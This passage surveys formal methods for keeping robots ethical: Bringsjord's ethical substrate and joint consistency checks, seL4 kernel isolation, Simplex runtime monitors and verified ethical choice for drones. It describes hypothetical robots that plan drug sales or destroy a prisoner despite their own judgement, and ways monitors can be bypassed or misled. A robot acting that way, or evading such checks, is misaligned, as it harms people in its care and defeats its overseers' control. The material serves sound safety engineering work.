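KB_Robot ∪ KB_M ∪ M_OB ∪ M_OP ∪ M_IM ⊢ ⊥

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord identify this with the approach of the 2006 paper, which Bringsjord had co-written, and they now consider it inadequate. The substrate instead pools the statements of all the modules, M, N and so on, and adds the robot's own ethical lists:

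KB_Robot ∪ R_OB ∪ R_OP ∪ R_IM ∪ (KB_M ∪ M_OB ∪ M_OP ∪ M_IM) ∪ (KB_N ∪ N_OB ∪ N_OP ∪ N_IM) ∪ … ⊢ ⊥

They illustrate the difference with a simplified version of the care-robot story. The robot has an information-gathering module called GEN and the empathy module, COLT. COLT declares one obligation, to take care of the patient's needs. GEN contributes two facts: the patient needs money, and the robot has no legal way to earn any. The robot's designers have forbidden illegal acts. From these statements and the robot's general knowledge, a prover can reason as follows:

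| Step | Conclusion | Why it follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The robot takes care of the patient's needs | COLT makes this obligatory, and KB_Robot lists it as something the robot does |
| 2 | The robot gives the patient money | GEN reports that the patient needs money, and KB_Robot says that taking care of this need means giving money |
| 3 | The robot has money | It cannot give what it does not have |
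| 4 | The robot sells drugs or does some other, legal activity | KB_Robot lists no other source of money |
| 5 | The robot sells drugs | GEN rules out the legal activity |
| 6 | The robot performs an illegal act | KB_Robot says that selling drugs is illegal |
| 7 | Contradiction | The designers have forbidden illegal acts |

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord ran the example through SNARK, a standard theorem prover, which found the inconsistency. The one-at-a-time check misses it. The check of COLT doesn't include the fact that the patient needs money, so the reasoning stops after step 1. In the check of GEN, the reasoning can reach the illegal act, but GEN itself forbids nothing and the check leaves out the designers' prohibition.

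The published example slightly overstates the need to combine modules. KB_Robot already lists taking care of the patient's needs, so GEN's facts and the designers' prohibition produce the contradiction without COLT. If that premise came only from COLT, as the story suggests, each module would pass on its own even with the prohibition included, and only the joint check would fail. Still, a module can be safe until someone installs another, so the substrate has to check the whole set after every change.

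The substrate also has to repeat the check whenever the robot learns something. The company installs COLT before the robot meets this patient, when GEN has no information that he needs money. Certifying the installation would therefore not prevent the drug-selling plan. The substrate would have to catch the plan later, through its other duty of examining plans themselves.

### What the modules declare

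The joint check is reliable only if the statements it receives are accurate and complete. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say that a module may come with a description, or software may construct one automatically. In the first case, the start-up has to describe its own product and may do so badly. If the start-up leaves all four sets empty, the module passes because it adds nothing that could cause a contradiction. A dishonest developer could do this deliberately.

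Automatic construction would remove the need to trust the developer, but no general procedure can predict an arbitrary program's behavior from its code. For a neural network, engineers would also have to decide which of its millions of numbers amount to a declaration that something is obligatory. They may be unable to produce a description that is both short enough to use and accurate enough to trust, even though logic is expressive enough to describe any program.

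The substrate must approve each action, which is a partial safeguard against a module with a false description. But the safeguard works only if the substrate can identify what it is approving. An instruction to "sell methamphetamine" plainly contradicts the prohibition, but "heat the flask to 80 degrees" contradicts it only if something connects the flask with the drug.

The robot's own knowledge can also be incomplete. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord mention in a footnote that COLT might invent a drug that is equally addictive but not yet illegal. The premise that selling drugs is illegal would be false for this drug, and the derivation would stop at step 5 with no contradiction. A prohibition on harming patients might block the plan, but someone would have to write that rule and the facts linking the drug to harm.

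### When the logic raises a false alarm

Standard deontic logic does not produce the contradiction that step 7 requires. In that logic, "illegal acts are forbidden" and "the robot performs an illegal act" can both be true, because agents sometimes break rules. The software can get a contradiction in only two ways, and both cause problems.

It can read "forbidden" as "does not happen". The example then works, but the premises become inconsistent as soon as the robot records a real violation, such as a visitor smoking on a ward where smoking is forbidden.

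The software can instead pass the obligation down the chain, so that a duty to take care of the patient's needs becomes a duty to sell drugs, which conflicts with the duty not to sell them. Standard deontic logic allows this only when each link follows by logic alone, so the software would have to treat "the patient needs money" as a logical truth. Standard deontic logic also makes every logical truth obligatory, so the robot would conclude that the patient ought to need money.

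Chisholm's paradox also produces false alarms. Once the robot misses a dose, a substrate that searches for contradictions would report an ethical conflict, although a nurse would see only a late dose. Disagreements over what is optional can also cause false alarms. If an entertainment module lists night-time music as optional and a ward module forbids it, the pooled statements are inconsistent, although the robot could simply follow the stricter rule. In classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so the substrate cannot use what it derives to determine how serious a conflict is and has to examine which premises caused it.

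The richer logic in Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's own systems is the deontic cognitive event calculus, which has operators for what an agent perceives, knows, believes, desires and intends. Its obligations carry a time and a condition:

O(a, t, φ, α)

This means that, at time t, agent a ought to do α if φ holds. The rule "If you missed the dose, do not record it" then has its own condition. Logicians developed conditional obligations largely to handle cases like Chisholm's.

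### When the prover runs out of time

Consistency is harder to check in a more expressive logic. A program can always determine whether statements in the simple propositional logic of the drug example are consistent. No program can always do this for first-order logic, which can express claims about all patients or some drugs. A suitable prover will eventually find any contradiction that exists, but it may search forever if there is none. The group's calculus is even more expressive than first-order logic.

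In *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us*, a set of lecture slides that reproduces pages from an earlier paper, Bringsjord and Giancola (2019) explain that logic can describe any module because theorem proving in first-order logic can simulate any computation. This makes the scheme general, but it also means that the check cannot always give an answer. A check that did would also determine whether any given program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible.

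The substrate needs a time limit and a rule for what happens when it is reached. Under the 2006 method, a robot without a proof of permissibility does not act. The 2015 check searches for a contradiction, so if it finds none in time, the action would naturally go ahead. The substrate could treat a timeout as a refusal, but a care robot might then stand idle by the bed while the prover ran. In 2006, Bringsjord and colleagues estimated that an ethical code, its general truths and its workplace facts would come to no more than four million formulas, and they thought provers could already handle that many quickly enough. The 2019 slides report a proof that took 2 milliseconds. These figures are encouraging for proofs that exist and are easy to find, but they don't limit how long a hard search might take.

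The direction of the search also affects verification. A theorem prover is too large and complicated to be a good reference monitor. In a footnote, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord mention letting an unverified program find the proof and verifying only the small program that checks each step. This suits the 2006 policy well, because a robot could submit a proof that an action is permissible and the checker would reject it if any step were wrong. It suits the joint check less well, because a failed search for a contradiction leaves no proof to inspect. The prover can sometimes show that the statements are consistent by constructing a situation in which they are all true, but no method always succeeds for logics this expressive.

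### What a minimal repair might delete

When the substrate finds a contradiction during an installation, it can reject the new module. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also consider repair, in which the software would isolate a smallest set of premises that produces the contradiction and look for the fewest additions, deletions or changes that make the statements consistent again.

In the drug example, eight premises produce the contradiction, and deleting any one of them removes it. The substrate could delete the requirement to take care of the patient's needs, which seems the obvious choice. It could also delete the prohibition on illegal acts, or the fact that the patient needs money, which would leave the robot wrong about its patient. Each of these repairs is a single change, so a rule that counts changes would rank them equally.

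Designers could fix part of this by ranking the premises, so that the software removes obligations that came with new modules first and never deletes the robot's own prohibitions. The ranking would then be as important as the ethical code and would need protection too.

A second difficulty is that changing a module's description does not change the module. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say that the repair must also change the module's workings to match the new statements. This may be easy for a list of rules, but for a neural network it would mean retraining or editing the network until the deleted obligation no longer influenced its behaviour, and they give no method for doing so.

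### What the group had built

By 2015, the group had designed an ethical reasoner for DIARC, a robot control platform that collaborators at Tufts University developed. The reasoner has four levels. The first, a very fast, shallow level modelled on software behind IBM's quiz-playing system Watson, decides whether a situation needs ethical reasoning. If so, the second looks for a similar past case. If that gives no confident answer, the third reasons in the deontic cognitive event calculus. The fourth adds conditionals about what would have happened in other circumstances, such as "if Jones had been more empathetic, Smith would have thrived".

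Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that this reasoner is not an ethical substrate. They require a substrate to cover every plan, action and software change, but DIARC calls the reasoner only when a situation appears ethically charged. If the shallow level fails to detect that a request is ethically important, the three slower levels never process it.

They explain that their laboratory had no operating-system access to healthcare or military robots, so they could write only high-level modules. A hospital's IT staff or an enemy hacker could disconnect even a perfect module of this kind. They also say that the substrate had not yet been formally verified, and that verifying it would be harder than verifying an ordinary operating system because it adds an exceptionally expressive logic. Very few people have the training for such work. They hoped for help from a US defence research programme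 that turned parts of verification into computer games, so that players without that training could contribute.

The 2015 chapter therefore supports the proposal with an argument and one small demonstration of the joint check. No verified substrate existed, and no protected one existed on the kinds of robot the chapter warns about.

### The akratic robot

The group had already tried a related idea on real robots. Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and colleagues (2014), in *Akratic robots and the computational logic thereof*, studied akrasia, the ancient Greek term for acting against one's own better judgement. Their definition, which Bringsjord and Giancola reproduce in the 2019 slides, follows Augustine. Roughly, an agent is akratic if there is an obligatory action and a forbidden action such that:

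1. The agent believes it ought to perform the obligatory action.
2. It desires to perform the forbidden one.
3. Performing the forbidden action rules out the obligatory one.
4. The agent knows this.
5. When the time comes, the desire overrides the belief.
6. The agent performs the forbidden action.
7. It does so because of the desire.
8. Later, it believes it should have performed the obligatory action instead.

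A robot's "beliefs" and "desires" are formulas in its knowledge bases. The robot is akratic if formulas for these conditions follow from the pooled knowledge of its operating system and modules. The seventh condition requires that the prover be able to derive that the forbidden action happens when the desire is among the premises, and be unable to derive this when the desire is removed.

The demonstration uses a small Nao humanoid called Robert, who begins as a rescue robot with a self-defence module. Small wheeled robots called sparkbots have knocked him over, leaving him with a lasting desire to destroy them. His handlers later assign him to hold prisoners and install a detainee module, which an earlier check had supposedly shown to be harmless. Robert then captures a sparkbot that he has been ordered to detain. In one version, he proves that he ought not to destroy the prisoner but destroys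 it anyway. In the other, the group's ethical reasoner, connected at the operating-system level, stops him.

Much as in the drug example, this happens because individually harmless modules produce a forbidden action together. The group argues that a robot would show such apparent weakness of will because of poor engineering. This explanation is more useful than temptation because it directs attention to how people combine modules.

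The demonstration provides only limited evidence about protection, though. The researchers wrote the modules, the desire and the order, so the logic had an accurate description of everything that mattered. They also assume the property a protected module most needs, which is that nobody can remove or modify the operating-system layer.

### The ethical operating system since 2019

The substrate has since become part of a larger programme. The 2019 slides present four steps for building moral machines: choose an ethical theory and code, automate the reasoning, build the result into an "ethical OS", and install that in a robot. They also replace the three categories of obligatory, optional and forbidden with seven, which run from "deviltry" to "heroic". In one example, a Nao robot infers that diving to save a character called Bert would be heroic, because it would bring a large benefit and is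 not obligatory. The robot then dives. The 2015 scheme would classify the dive as optional, which gives a robot no reason to choose it.

Bringsjord and Govindarajulu defend the four steps in a joint position paper, *A Partially Synthesized Position on the Automation of Machine Ethics* (Nallur, Dennis and colleagues, 2023). They still say that only an ethical substrate can guarantee that a robot's chosen code stays in force against threats such as cybercriminals. They also say that artificial moral agents now exist, and cite their 2017 work on the doctrine of double effect, which permits harm as a side effect of preventing something much worse, but not intended harm. Their co-authors, the computer scientists Vivek Nallur and Louise Dennis, doubt that the definitions behind this claim capture what most writers mean by a moral agent. The paper's main example of the four steps is a hypothetical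 freight company whose robots can divert a runaway train towards one robot to save five.

In the paper, Bringsjord and Govindarajulu acknowledge that, after considerable effort to formalise the main ethical theories, they find any two of them inconsistent with each other and have no solution ready to recommend. If a hospital blended theories as the 2006 paper suggested, the substrate's joint check could find a contradiction before anyone installed a module. Narrow rules, such as one for painkillers and another for mercy killing, might avoid this by never applying to the same case. But Nallur argues that more than one principle usually applies to a real problem, so a method that starts by choosing a theory leaves out much of the difficulty.

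The group has also continued work on explanation. In the 2006 paper, it promised proofs in ordinary English, so that human overseers could understand exactly what a robot was doing. The publication list of the group's laboratory (RAIR Lab, 2022) includes a paper called *Toward Generating Natural-Language Explanations of Modal Logic Proofs*. The title suggests that the group was still some way from fulfilling that promise.

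In the position paper, Dennis objects that a prover can reason correctly and still reach a harmful decision because of the facts engineers give it. Her example is a smart home that follows the doctrine of double effect and must turn on the lights for an evacuation at night. If an engineer has labelled electricity use as harmful and as an intended consequence of turning on the lights, the doctrine forbids turning them on, and the system fails the people inside. Dennis concludes that engineers have to validate this ethical knowledge separately, even when the reasoning is correct by construction. One method she recommends is model checking, which would report any path through the evacuation in which the lights stay off.

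## What verified kernels and runtime monitors can guarantee

The ethical substrate works only if no other program can alter it, send commands that bypass it or keep it from running. Engineers who build operating systems and aircraft have worked on these problems for decades, mostly to prevent crashes and intrusions. That work produced seL4, the verified kernel that helped inspire the substrate.

### What a kernel does

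A kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware. It determines which program runs next, what memory each program can use and which programs can exchange messages, so a bug in the kernel can defeat every protection in the software that runs on it. Heiser (2026) notes in *seL4* that mainstream operating systems contain tens of millions of lines of code, and cites a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per thousand lines. At that rate, ten million lines would contain 10,000 to 30,000 bugs.

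seL4 is a microkernel, which means that it keeps only the functions that need full control of the hardware. Drivers, file systems and network software run as ordinary programs outside it. The kernel itself has about 10,000 to 12,000 lines.

A program on seL4 needs a capability for everything it uses. A capability is a record inside the kernel that identifies an object, such as a block of memory or a message channel, and lists what the holder may do with it. Suppose the care robot runs a planner, an empathy module, an ethics checker and a motor driver as separate programs. The planner and the empathy module have capabilities to send messages to the checker, and only the checker has one to send messages to the motor driver. The empathy module can then move the robot only through the checker, even if its code is badly written. This meets the reference monitor's requirement that the system always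 invoke the checker.

### What the proof covers

The central proof about seL4 shows that the kernel's C code does what its specification describes and nothing else, a property called functional correctness. If the specification requires the kernel to reject a message from a program without the right capability, the proof rules out any sequence of inputs that would get the message through. For some processors, another tool proves that the compiled machine code matches the C code, so engineers do not have to trust the compiler.

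A specification can itself be faulty, so the kernel's developers also proved that it has three security properties, which the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* defines roughly as follows:

- Integrity: a program cannot change data without authorisation.
- Availability: a program cannot interfere with another program's access to resources.
- Confidentiality: a program cannot learn another program's information without authorisation.

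Engineers call the combination of these properties isolation. Integrity matters most for an ethics checker, because it prevents the empathy module from rewriting the checker's rules.

The first proof of functional correctness took 11 person-years, not counting work on reusable tools, and required 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of C. Heiser reports that the effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so doubling the specification takes about four times the work. This is a strong reason to keep an ethical reasoner out of the kernel. If the reasoner runs as an ordinary program, the existing proof still applies and the kernel still isolates the program, but the reasoner needs its own proof.

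The seL4 Foundation, which maintains the kernel, says nobody has found a functional-correctness defect in the verified code since the team finished the proof in 2009. Over the same period, developers found small defects in every class of the kernel's unverified code. The foundation has an interest in reporting good results, but others can check the public code and proofs.

### What the proof assumes

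The proof depends on several assumptions, which the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists. The main ones for a robot are:

- The hardware works as its makers describe, and nobody has tampered with it.
- The kernel's assembly code, about 340 lines on Arm processors, is correct.
- About 1,200 lines of boot code load the kernel correctly.
- Devices that write directly to memory do not overwrite the kernel.

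The first assumption excludes a thief who takes the robot apart. The last one affects ordinary robots too, since cameras and network cards often write directly to memory. Engineers must verify these devices' drivers or add hardware that restricts where the devices can write.

The security properties also depend on how engineers configure the system. If they give the empathy module a capability for the motor driver, the kernel will let the module use it, and every theorem about the kernel will still be true. The integrity proof protects the checker only from programs that the configuration does not authorise.

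### The kernel in 2026

In March 2026, Heiser reported that the proofs covered only systems that use a single processor core, a significant restriction for robots that process video. The confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors was also unfinished, but the verification company Proofcraft has since completed it, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*.

Another recent proof matters more for an ethics checker because it covers a newer version of seL4 that lets engineers limit each program's share of processor time, such as two microseconds in every ten for a network driver. Even a checker with correct code and protected memory is useless if a busy planner takes so much processor time that the checker finishes after the robot has moved. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026), from July, reports that the newer version now has a functional-correctness proof on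 64-bit RISC-V processors and that work on 64-bit Arm continues. Work on these proofs uncovered several of the bugs that the release fixed.

A later release, 17.0.0, mainly fixed problems in code that the proofs do not cover. The AI company Anthropic had reported some of them.

The seL4 kernel has protected autonomous aircraft for years, and the Chinese carmaker NIO has shipped it in electric cars since 2024. But it is hard to build on because it comes without a file system, network software or device drivers. Heiser says most successful projects either worked closely with seL4's creators or hired several graduates of UNSW Sydney, his university. Newer systems built on seL4 supply many of the missing parts.

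### A quadcopter and a helicopter

The best evidence that this kind of isolation works on a moving machine comes from High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. Its researchers started with a small quadcopter, then moved to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself.

Each aircraft has two main computers. The flight computer reads the sensors and controls the motors, and the mission computer handles the camera and the link to the ground station. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes how the team used seL4 to divide the mission computer's software into isolated parts. On the quadcopter, the camera and Wi-Fi software ran inside an ordinary copy of Linux, which the team assumed an intruder might control. Linux could communicate only with a small trusted component, which forwarded a command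 to the flight computer only after authenticating that it came from the ground station.

The team verified only part of the software. On the helicopter, Boeing's engineers first moved the existing software onto seL4 as a single block, then split it into isolated blocks, and finally rewrote the critical ones. They left the camera software as it was. Most of these engineers were not verification specialists.

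In the security assessment described in DARPA's *HACMS*, professional testers quickly took control of the helicopter's computers before the changes, but failed to do so in six weeks afterward. DARPA then let them start with control of the camera's software, and they could not affect anything outside it. In 2017 they tried again while the helicopter was in the air with test pilots on board, and failed.

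DARPA describes the testers' confinement as a mathematical guarantee, but *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* is more cautious. The proofs covered the kernel and much of its configuration, but the argument that the whole aircraft was secure remained informal. An intruder in the camera software could still send false data to the rest of the mission computer, which therefore had to check what it received. This would be a serious problem for an ethics checker that used the camera to tell patients apart, because an intruder could mislead the checker without tampering with it.

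Isolation also doesn't stop harmful commands from people who have permission to send them. In *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks*, Amorim, Taylor and colleagues (2025) added a checker that tests each command against rules before the autopilot receives it. One rule is that a drone may not release its parachute while it is climbing. The checker still needs isolation, because without it faulty or malicious network software could send commands that bypass the checker.

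Amorim and colleagues tested the design only in simulation. The average delay per message rose from 3.4 to 4.1 milliseconds with one common autopilot and from 1.0 to 6.9 milliseconds with another, but the drone remained easy to control. They acknowledge that a skilled pilot might break the parachute rule to slow the drone and avoid a head-on crash. Their checker would block the command unless someone had changed the rule in advance.

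### The Simplex pattern

A checker that only blocks commands can leave a moving machine in danger, since a robot rolling towards a person needs to brake. The Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, handles this by pairing two controllers. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes an unverified complex controller, a verified safety controller, and a monitor that switches from the first to the second when the machine is about to violate a safety limit. *Certified Control* (2021) gives the Boeing 777 as an example of the general approach. The aircraft's main controller is highly optimised, while a secondary controller based on the older 747 keeps the aircraft within the limits of that simpler design.

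*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the safety controller does not have to be able to do the main controller's job. A care robot's safety controller, for example, might only apply the brakes. A small verified program can therefore limit the damage from a large neural network.

The monitor has to switch to the safety controller while that controller can still keep the system safe. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes a test that the monitor runs before each control interval. The monitor predicts what would happen if the complex controller stayed in charge for one more interval and the safety controller then took over. If the result could be unsafe, the monitor switches immediately. The guarantee holds only if the monitor and the safety controller run in every interval, which requires the kind of time limits that seL4's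 newer version enforces.

### A stopping-distance monitor

Suppose the care robot must stay at least half a metre from people. The monitor checks the distance every T seconds. The robot's current speed is v, its greatest acceleration is a, and its braking deceleration is b. The distance sensor can be wrong by up to e, and m is the required clearance. For a person who is standing still, the monitor must switch to braking if the measured distance is less than

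D = m + e + (vT + ½aT²) + (v + aT)² / 2b

The first bracket is the farthest the robot could travel before the next check, and the last term is the distance it would then need to stop. Let T be 0.1 seconds, a and b both 1 m/s², e 0.05 metres and m 0.5 metres. At 1 m/s, the robot could travel 0.105 metres and reach 1.1 m/s before the next check. It would then need 0.605 metres to stop. The threshold is therefore 0.5 + 0.05 + 0.105 + 0.605 = 1.26 metres.

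If the person might be walking towards the robot at 1.2 m/s, the monitor must also add the distance they could cover before the robot stops. The robot takes at most 1.2 seconds to stop from 1 m/s, which adds 1.44 metres.

| Robot's speed | Threshold, person standing still | Threshold, person approaching at 1.2 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.79 m | 1.63 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 1.26 m | 2.70 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 1.99 m | 4.03 m |

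Engineers could realistically verify a program this small for every possible input, but the result would still depend on the numbers they chose. If a wet floor halves the robot's braking power, a robot moving at 1 m/s could need 1.315 metres to stop. A person the robot measures as 1.26 metres away might actually be 1.21 metres away, so the robot could hit them at about 0.3 m/s even though its software followed the formula. Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, calls the difference between a model of the environment and the real one the "reality gap", and considers the environment arguably the biggest external challenge for verification.

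### Runtime assurance in aviation

Aviation engineers call the general method runtime assurance. ASTM's standard for it, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021), presents it as an alternative to proving a complex function safe at the design stage. An earlier edition covered only unmanned aircraft, and the 2021 title drops that limit. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain the reasons for the revision. They include staff of the US Federal Aviation Administration and Boeing, which suggests that the approach has support well beyond universities.

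*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) relaxes the original Simplex requirements. It replaces the advance proof about the safety controller with checks during operation, so even that controller can be a neural network. In one of its case studies, neural networks fly groups of simulated F-16 aircraft and sometimes issue unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevents collisions. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the pattern to perception, which matters because a monitor cannot respond to an obstacle that the robot has failed to detect.

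### Starting the right software

These guarantees no longer hold if someone replaces the kernel or the checker while the robot is switched off. Three common security mechanisms address this and related problems.

With secure boot, a chip in the robot contains a key from the manufacturer. When the robot starts, each program checks the digital signature on the next one before running it, from the first instructions up to the kernel and the ethics checker. A modified checker has no valid signature, so the robot will not start it. Anyone with the manufacturer's signing key can still sign a replacement that the robot will accept.

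A trusted execution environment, sometimes called an enclave, is a part of the processor whose memory other software, usually including the operating system, cannot read or change. An ethics checker inside one could stay intact even if an attacker broke into the rest of the robot's software. The operating system could still stop calling the checker or give it false information, so the motors would need to reject any command without the checker's signed approval.

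Remote attestation lets another computer check what software a robot is running. A chip in the robot calculates a short fingerprint of the software, signs it with a key that stays inside the chip, and sends it over the network. A hospital's server could compare the fingerprint with an approved list and deny patient records to a robot that does not match. The fingerprint identifies the software but does not show whether its rules are good.

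### Why distance is easier to check than deception

Verified kernels and runtime monitors can establish that a particular checker runs, runs on time and stays unaltered, if their assumptions hold. The value of this guarantee depends on the rule the checker applies.

The rule "Do not get too close to a person" suits a runtime monitor well. A rangefinder measures distance directly and with a known error. Distance can change only so fast, so the monitor can calculate when it has to act, and braking is nearly always a safe response. Engineers can apply the rule to every object so that the robot doesn't need to recognise people, although it would then keep away from chairs too. The rule still needs human judgement, because a robot that must stay half a metre away from people might be unable to hand anyone a bottle.

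The rule "Do not deceive the patient" is much harder to monitor. Suppose a woman with dementia asks the robot when her husband, who died years ago, is coming home. If the robot answers "He isn't here at the moment", the statement is true, but she will probably conclude that he is alive. To detect the deception, a monitor would need to predict what she will infer. It might also need information about whether she agreed, before her illness, to comforting answers of this kind. No sensor measures either. There is also no safe default action like braking, because silence could mislead her too, and the truth could make her grieve again.

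Designers can turn some parts of the rule into checks on data. For example, a monitor could compare any dose the robot mentions with the one in the patient's record and block the sentence if they differ. This check would be useful, but it would not block the answer about the husband.

*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes a similar limit in security. Its method works for properties that follow from how engineers divide a system into parts, but is less useful when a property depends on many trusted components or very large ones. The rule that only authenticated commands reach the flight computer depends on one small component. A rule against deception would depend on speech recognition, language understanding and a model of the patient all being correct.

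### Ethics modules on verified kernels

As of October 2026, no published work appears to run an ethics module on a verified kernel or inside a trusted execution environment. Amorim and colleagues' command checker is probably the closest, but its rules concern the drone's safety. The parts needed for such an experiment already exist. Collins Aerospace (2025) reports a first integration of seL4 with aircraft mission software, in slides on the US defence programme that also funds some of the kernel's verification. Its diagram of the mission software includes components for avoiding obstacles, managing the mission and choosing autonomous behaviours. An ethics checker could sit between these components and the autopilot.

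## Verified ethical choices for an unmanned aircraft

An ethics checker that sits between an aircraft's mission software and its autopilot needs a method for choosing between plans. Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher, Marija Slavkovik and Matt Webster, then all at the University of Liverpool, developed a method that they could also verify. Their main paper on it is *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016). An earlier paper by the same four, *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, describes the prototype, Ethan, a programming language for BDI agents. The earlier paper applies Ethan agents to three emergencies, which the group derived from discussions with a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot.

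### When the ordinary plans run out

Programmers give an Ethan agent a library of ordinary plans before the flight. Dennis and colleagues assume that these plans are ethical and have already been verified to follow the Rules of the Air, the traffic law for aircraft. Ethical reasoning begins only when no ordinary plan applies, or when the agent has tried one and it does not seem to be working. The agent then asks a separate planner for new plans, which nobody has checked.

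This keeps ethical reasoning out of routine flying but can also delay it when it is needed. A human pilot will break the Rules of the Air to save a life, as Dennis and colleagues point out, but an Ethan agent breaks them only when it has no lawful plans left. If a lawful right turn would take the aircraft into a group of paragliders, the agent would presumably turn right anyway, unless a programmer had foreseen the case.

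The agent's ethical policy is a ranked list of principles. The general version has four: do not harm people, do not harm animals, do not damage yourself, and do not damage property. Harming people is the most serious violation and damaging property the least. These principles are too abstract to test against a plan, since moving ten metres to the left might injure someone when the aircraft is on the ground but not when it is in the air. Designers therefore write concrete principles for each context, which in the prototype is a phase of flight such as take-off or landing, and rank each principle, with higher numbers for worse violations.

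The ranks for a particular context do not always follow the general order. In the general order, damaging property is less serious than damaging the aircraft. For a brake failure on the runway, however, the designers rank hitting the runway lights as worse than damaging the aircraft. This may well be sensible, because other aircraft need the lights, but it means that the designers judge the ranks anew for each context.

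To request new plans, the agent sends the planner its goal and the principles that apply. The planner returns a set of plans, each labeled with the principles it might violate. To compare two plans, the agent in effect starts at the highest rank and works down. At the first rank where the plans differ, the one with fewer violations is more ethical. A single violation at rank 4 therefore outweighs any number at rank 3.

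The labels do not record how likely or how severe a violation is. A plan with a one-in-a-million chance of hitting someone gets the same label as one with a 50 percent chance, so the agent treats the two as equally ethical if they are otherwise alike.

### An intruder on a collision course

In one of the three emergencies, the unmanned aircraft is cruising through civil airspace when an unknown aircraft approaches head-on. The pilot might be malicious or just badly trained. The Rules of the Air require a right turn, so the agent turns right and waits a short time. Its sensor still reports the intruder ahead. The agent has no other ordinary plan for avoiding a collision, so it calls the planner, which returns three plans:

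| Plan | Breaks the turn-right rule (rank 2) | Flies below 500 feet (rank 2) | May hit objects on the ground (rank 3) | May hit an aircraft (rank 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | Yes | No | No | No |
| Return to base | No | No | No | Yes |
| Emergency landing | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The other two plans each have a violation at rank 4, so the agent turns left. The intruder matches the turn. The agent never repeats a plan it has already tried for the same goal, so it must choose between returning to base and landing. Both risk hitting an aircraft, so they tie at rank 4. Only landing has a violation at rank 3, so the agent returns to base, which works in the scenario.

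### How AJPF checks the agent

Engineers usually write the model for a model checker by hand, as with the care robot's six states, and may describe the program wrongly. Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) reduces this risk by running the actual program. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) explains how AJPF works and applies it to a rewritten version of the Bristol group's consequence engine.

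In these languages, the interpreter that runs a BDI program is a Java program. Java programs ordinarily run on software called a virtual machine. Java PathFinder replaces it with a modified virtual machine that can follow every path a program might take. AJPF adapts Java PathFinder to BDI agents, so that engineers can state properties in terms of beliefs, goals and intentions.

For the intruder emergency, AJPF runs the agent until the agent reads its sensor, supplies one possible report, such as "intruder ahead", and then continues the run. It does the same at each later sensor reading. When the run ends, AJPF goes back to the last point where the sensor could have reported something else and tries that report instead. It repeats this until it has tried every possible report at every point.

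The intruder could appear or vanish at any moment, so every plan could succeed or fail, and AJPF covered every order in which the agent might try them. Dennis and colleagues checked four properties, one for each principle. The property for hitting an aircraft, φ₄, is

□(B concern(φ₄) → B others_violate([φ₄]))

The box means "always" and B means "the agent believes". The property means that whenever the agent has selected a plan that might hit an aircraft, every plan it has not yet tried might hit one too. The other three properties have the same form but list more harms. For example, if the selected plan might hit objects on the ground, every untried plan must risk hitting either those objects or an aircraft.

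All four properties held. Each check explored 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds on an ordinary desktop computer. Larger models can take far longer. In *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020), Nallur reports that verifying four properties for the group's aircraft took four days.

These four properties are slightly weaker than the rule the agent follows because they compare only the worst violations and do not test how the agent breaks ties. A faulty agent that tried the emergency landing before returning to base would satisfy all four, because returning to base might also hit an aircraft. Dennis and colleagues say that further properties of the same kind could establish that the agent always picks the most ethical plan.

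Dennis and colleagues also had to add beliefs and rules to the agent purely so that AJPF could refer to plans and principles. They consider this undesirable because the additions could affect how the program behaves.

AJPF removes one source of error by running the real program, but engineers must still define which inputs the agent can receive from its environment and when. It does not check any part of the system outside the agent. Fisher (2015) said in a workshop talk that verifying the agent establishes what a system tries to do and why, but not what it does.

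### What the agent knows

In 2016, Dennis and colleagues reported that they could verify that the agent chooses, "to the best of its beliefs", the most ethical plan available. A plan that violates any principle always ranks below one that violates none, so the agent never executes a plan it knows to be unethical unless it has no ethical plan.

The agent "knows" that a plan is unethical only if the planner has labelled it so. In another of the emergencies, the aircraft is low on fuel and cannot find a safe place to land, so the planner offers three sites:

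| Landing site | What the landing puts at risk, with ranks |
|---|---|
| Field with overhead power lines | Critical infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3), the 500-foot rule (2), the aircraft itself (1) |
| Field with people in it | People (5), the 500-foot rule (2) |
| Empty public road | Critical infrastructure (4), the 500-foot rule (2) |

With these labels, the agent lands on the road. If the planner fails to label the people in the second field, that field's worst violation is only at rank 2, so the agent lands there. The guarantee still holds, because this was the most ethical plan to the best of the agent's beliefs. A false label can also cause harm, since the agent chooses the power lines if the planner wrongly reports people on the road.

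Wrong perceptions can stop the ethical reasoning from starting. Under one rule in the intruder program, the agent concludes that it has avoided a collision whenever it does not believe there is an aircraft ahead. If the sensor breaks during the first turn and stops reporting, the agent drops its belief about the intruder, concludes that the turn worked and goes back to cruising without ever calling the planner. AJPF would find no error in this run, since the agent responded correctly to what it believed. Programmers could require a positive report that the way is clear, which would help with a sensor that stops reporting but not with one that wrongly reports a clear sky.

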